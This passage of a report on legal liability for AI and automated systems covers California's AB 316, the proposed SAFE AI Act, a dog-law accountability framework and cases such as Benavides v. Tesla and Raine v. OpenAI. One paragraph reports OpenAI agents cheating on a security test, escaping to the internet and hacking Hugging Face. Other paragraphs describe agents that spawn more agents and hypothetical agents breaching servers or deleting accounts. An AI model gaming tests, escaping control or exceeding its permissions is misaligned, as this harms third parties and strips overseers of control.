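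Under AB 316, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or who else was at fault. The defendant can't argue that the agent decided to act by itself, but a competent lawyer could often use the same facts to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

The law should still make some difference. Mock jurors were willing to assign part of the fault to an AI system, but a defendant in California will find it hard to ask a real jury to do the same. The jury will have to consider what people did, such as granting an agent permission to delete accounts or shipping one that never asks for confirmation.

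### The SAFE AI Act and rival bills

The proposed SAFE AI Act would create federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI models. Two Democrats and a Republican in Congress released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the later discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

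Such a rule would relieve operators of some of the risk that an agent does something nobody asked for. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as unintended. If an agent that was supposed to tidy a database breaks into another company's server, neither the operator nor the developer intended it. The shop manager's case is harder because the manager wanted the agent to delete accounts, but not the ones it deleted. The developer would say that the agent followed its instructions, and the manager would say that any sensible assistant would have checked the telephone orders.

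Other proposals would put more of the risk on developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". Developers of open-weight models might stay liable even for altered versions, since they can foresee that some people will remove the restrictions. The model bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to business customers, which would undermine terms of service that make customers responsible for everything an agent does.

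According to VentureBeat, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would, by contrast, have protected developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would have kept their usual duty to exercise professional judgement. That division is sensible if professionals use the disclosures to catch errors. But if they mostly accept what the tool recommends, developers are best able to prevent those errors, and the bill would protect them while leaving professionals to face the lawsuits.

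### A proposal based on the law of dogs

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. Their "canine agentic framework", described in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), is modelled on medieval English law, which treated domesticated dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, foxes and wolves differently.

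| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for business owners | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of AI systems classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls would pay for the harm those systems cause, and the pit bulls would need closer regulation. People would mostly tolerate systems classed as foxes, although a creator who deliberately released a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still be liable. Medieval communities tried to eliminate wolves, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable under existing law for AI systems classed as wolves.

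Farrar gives a real incident from July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the agents had a known owner, so the incident looks more like a pit bull that slipped its lead, and OpenAI can be held responsible. Losing control of a system shouldn't make it a wolf, because then an owner could escape liability by being careless enough.

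Traditional animal law is also useful for how it treats knowledge. The keeper of a wild animal was liable for injuries even after taking every care. A dog's keeper who had taken the same care was liable only if they already knew that particular dog was dangerous, though many American states now hold owners liable for a first bite too. Applied to AI, the older dog rule would put a provider on notice after the first reports of a particular kind of harm, but it would also reward providers that avoid learning about harms.

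The dog analogy is weakest on how to divide responsibility between provider and operator. A dog usually has one owner, who trains it and decides when to let it off the lead, and the breeder is rarely involved after the sale. An AI provider often keeps running the model on its own servers, where it can retrain, restrict or switch off the model while the operator is using it. Both companies therefore have some control over the model, and the framework, at least as Farrar describes it, doesn't explain how much each should pay when it causes harm.

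## Court decisions when the maker blames the user

Providers sued over an accident often argue that the operator alone caused it. A jury considered that argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case also shows how much a provider can know about one careless customer.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla's Autopilot switched on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. The undisputed facts appear in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial.

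Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he did this. About a minute later, McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

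McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. At 62 miles per hour, that is about 11 seconds. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away and McGee was looking at the floor. The two sides disputed whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

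McGee admitted he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). A driver can accept being in charge and still expect the car to catch a mistake.

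McGee did not use Autopilot entirely as provided. He let it steer but overrode its speed. He also used it outside its intended purpose, since the owner's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads. However, he had never read the manual, and the car let him switch Autopilot on anyway.

Tesla's records also showed that McGee was a habitually inattentive driver. If a driver ignored enough warnings to pay attention, the car switched Autopilot off for the rest of the trip, which the court papers call a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded all this but gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

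### Why the case reached a jury

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee's negligence was the only legal cause of the crash. She refused in June 2025. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so her ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could find against Tesla.

The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, had recommended both kinds of change to six carmakers, but Tesla didn't respond to the board. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac already restricted its own system to suitable roads. Tesla argued that the federal car safety regulator had rejected the board's recommendations, and that industry guidance left drivers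 to decide when to use such features.

Causation was the plaintiffs' weakest point. Their experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and one of them had no study showing that Autopilot drivers reach for dropped objects more often. But the plaintiffs only needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash, and Florida law allows an injury to have several legal causes. Judge Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

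Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom thought the question was instead whether drivers would know the danger of *relying on Autopilot* to avoid a collision, and that Tesla's publicity had made this danger less obvious. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

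There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he didn't think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. Neither point affected whether the danger was obvious, because that test concerns an ordinary consumer. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. A company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars can expect that rate of misunderstanding to put many confused drivers on the road.

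Tesla's dashboard messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention that ignoring this could kill someone, so Judge Bloom regarded them as instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention death. Under Florida law, a driver who never reads a warning usually can't blame its wording, but a jury could still consider whether Tesla had made the manual too hard to access on the car's touchscreen.

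Judge Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. Under Florida law, if marketing misleads a driver who then hits a bystander, the bystander can't sue over the misleading statement itself and can only use it as evidence of a bad design or a poor warning.

### The verdict

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Like the participants in the vignette studies of shared driving, the jurors put more of the blame on the human. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the date of the verdict.

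Tesla had to pay its share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, and all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| *All compensatory damages* | *$129 million* | *$42.57 million* |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
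| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.57 million** |

McGee's 67% share came to about $86 million, but he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Condon reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Blaming the user works best when the user is the one suing, so the result might have been very different if McGee had sued. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, and that a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states. An earlier post from the school, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been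 drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case was still pending in July 2026.

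Tesla's main argument is that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several business groups filed in support, lists the three features that the plaintiffs said were missing:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
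- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The business groups argue that these features weren't standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for threats that aren't real and cause a crash behind it. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature at all, since nobody would have demanded these additions in a car without Autopilot.

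The point about braking is strong, but it is weaker against the other two features, which were supposed to keep McGee from relying on Autopilot, not to stop a car that was about to hit something. Cadillac's restriction shows that at least one of them was practical. It is much harder to know whether either would have kept his eyes on the road.

The same brief argues that drivers already know they must watch the road, and that adding warnings about obvious risks will lead people to ignore all warnings. That may well be true, but if people ignore warnings, Tesla will also find it harder to rely on the ones in its manual.

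The plaintiffs argued before trial that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that McGee's mistake was a predictable result of Autopilot's design. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that responsibility was shared. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* quotes him calling the case an indictment of Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system" rather than of autonomous vehicles in general.

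Tesla probably has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Federal judges applying state law normally follow rulings by state appeals courts. But Judge Bloom treated *Benavides* differently because the plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

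Another dispute is over how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom based the limit on the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters would base it on Tesla's $42.57 million share, and they argue that the US Constitution requires an even lower figure.

| If the appeals court... | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
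|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limits them to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Removes them | None | $42.57 million |
| Rejects liability altogether | None | None |

The business groups give the example of a company that is 1% at fault for $1 million in losses. Under Judge Bloom's approach, it would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Their alternative also has an odd result, because if the jury had found McGee 90% at fault, Tesla's maximum punitive damages would have fallen to about $39 million even though Tesla had done the same things.

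Tesla also says that the plaintiffs inflamed the jury with evidence about Musk, other accidents and missing crash data. It told the court that it had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden the data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Judge Bloom nonetheless sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data the company had said did not exist. Jurors don't explain their awards, so some of the $200 million may reflect how Tesla behaved after the crash. That would make the award a less reliable guide to what a maker should pay for a misleading design.

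### ChatGPT and the death of a teenager

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, the company said in its answer that the user had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

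The company also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited use for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming him for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". As of late 2025, no court had decided which side was right.

The two arguments concern different parts of use as provided. OpenAI's is about the intended purpose, which its terms define, while Edelson's is about the chatbot's behaviour in the conversation, where a user does little except write messages and read the replies. Both could be accurate, in which case the court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen this use and prevented the harm. It isn't surprising that some teenagers in distress will confide in a chatbot that millions of people use, or that they won't read its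 terms first.

The 100 referrals may help either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had built in a safeguard that operated repeatedly. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, so the family can ask why the conversations continued as they did. Settling this requires reading the replies that came between the referrals.

After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and get an alert if it detects possible distress. The family could cite these controls as evidence that a safer design was practical. They would still have to show that the controls would probably have made a difference. That is painful to argue and hard to prove, as it was for the *Benavides* plaintiffs.

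### Answers that users could have checked

Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results. In June 2026, a German court held the company liable for their content. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court considered the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

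That reasoning makes particular sense when the harm falls on someone other than the user. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. Readers might have been able to check the claim, but MacIsaac could not make them check it.

Schneier, a security researcher, estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries every second. He multiplies more than five trillion searches a year by an error rate of about 10%. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Even one-hundredth of that figure would be 160 errors a second. Google is better placed to reduce that number than any individual reader.

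An American court came closer to accepting the defence that users should have known better. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge dismissed a radio host's libel claim after ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. This decision and the Google one applied different laws to different products, so they don't flatly contradict each other. A person who deliberately questions a chatbot and sees a warning may be expected to be more sceptical than someone who reads a summary at the top of a search page.

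The Air Canada case is older and smaller. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's written policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay.

In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It also rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

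Air Canada was the operator because it provided the chatbot to its customers. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and followed the answer. The tribunal didn't let Air Canada blame the chatbot or Moffatt, but it didn't consider whether the software supplier should share the cost.

### The Uber safety driver

Some proceedings concern only the operator. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone.

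The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety assessment and weak supervision. Uber could have reviewed video of its drivers to see whether they were watching the road, but rarely did.

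Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez and McGee made much the same mistake, but Vasquez had less of an excuse in one respect. McGee had bought a car that its maker advertised as extraordinarily capable, while Uber had trained and was paying Vasquez to supervise an unfinished system. But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly, which was to watch a machine alone for hours and react within seconds. A civil jury could have divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber, which was not possible in a criminal prosecution of Vasquez alone.

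### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have been stricter still with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document that cited fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He especially criticized them for standing by the cases after the other side questioned whether they existed.

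In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York referred another lawyer for possible discipline for citing an invented case. It held that lawyers must at least read the decisions they cite and so confirm that those decisions exist.

In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming imposed similar sanctions, fining three lawyers from two firms over a document containing cases that one firm's in-house AI tool had invented. Two of the three had not written the document but had allowed their names to appear on it. All three had a duty to check what they signed, regardless of where the tool came from.

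This seems fair, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has promised the court to do so. It is also a narrow test, because these judges were enforcing rules on the lawyers in front of them and did not need to ask whether the provider knew that lawyers were relying on invented cases or could have made such cases less likely.

### What persuaded the courts

The operator's training explains much of the difference between these outcomes. Lawyers are trained to check sources, and Vasquez was paid to supervise, so courts treated their failure to check as their fault. Moffatt was a customer with no reason to doubt the website, and the tribunal did not expect him to check it. McGee falls in between because he had a driving licence and knew that he was responsible, but Tesla had not trained him to use a system whose design encouraged him to relax.

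Warnings protected OpenAI in *Walters* much more than they protected Tesla and Google. The difference seems to depend on whether the warning reached the person who needed it and was consistent with everything else the company told them. Tesla's manual was clear, but its commercial gave nearly the opposite impression. Google's argument that people know not to trust AI blindly is hard to reconcile with its decision to put AI answers above everything else on the page.

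In *Benavides*, Tesla's knowledge mattered most, at least to the judge. The safety board's recommendation and the 23 strikeouts allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Tesla knew about the general problem and about this driver. AI companies collect the same kind of evidence when they log conversations or count how often users approve an agent's actions. In *Raine*, OpenAI has introduced some of this evidence in its own defence.

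Most of these decisions have little formal authority over other courts.

| Decision | Is it final? | Does it bind other courts? |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides* | No, on appeal as of July 2026 | Not yet. A published appeal ruling would bind lower federal courts in three states |
| *Raine* | No ruling as of late 2025 | No |
| German ruling on Google | Schneier treated it as open to reversal in June 2026 | Generally no, though other German courts may follow its reasoning |
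| Air Canada | Yes, the airline said it would comply | No |
| *Walters* | The judgment ended the case in the trial court | No |
| Uber safety driver | Yes, after a guilty plea | No |
| *Mata* | The trial court imposed the fine in 2023 | No |
| *Park* | The appeals court ruled in 2024 | Yes, lower federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |

The Eleventh Circuit could also decide *Benavides* without saying much about operators. If it only cuts the punitive damages, the 67% and 33% shares of fault will stand, but only as one jury's view of one crash. A ruling that McGee was the sole legal cause would matter far more, because makers could cite it whenever a user ignored an instruction and admitted fault.
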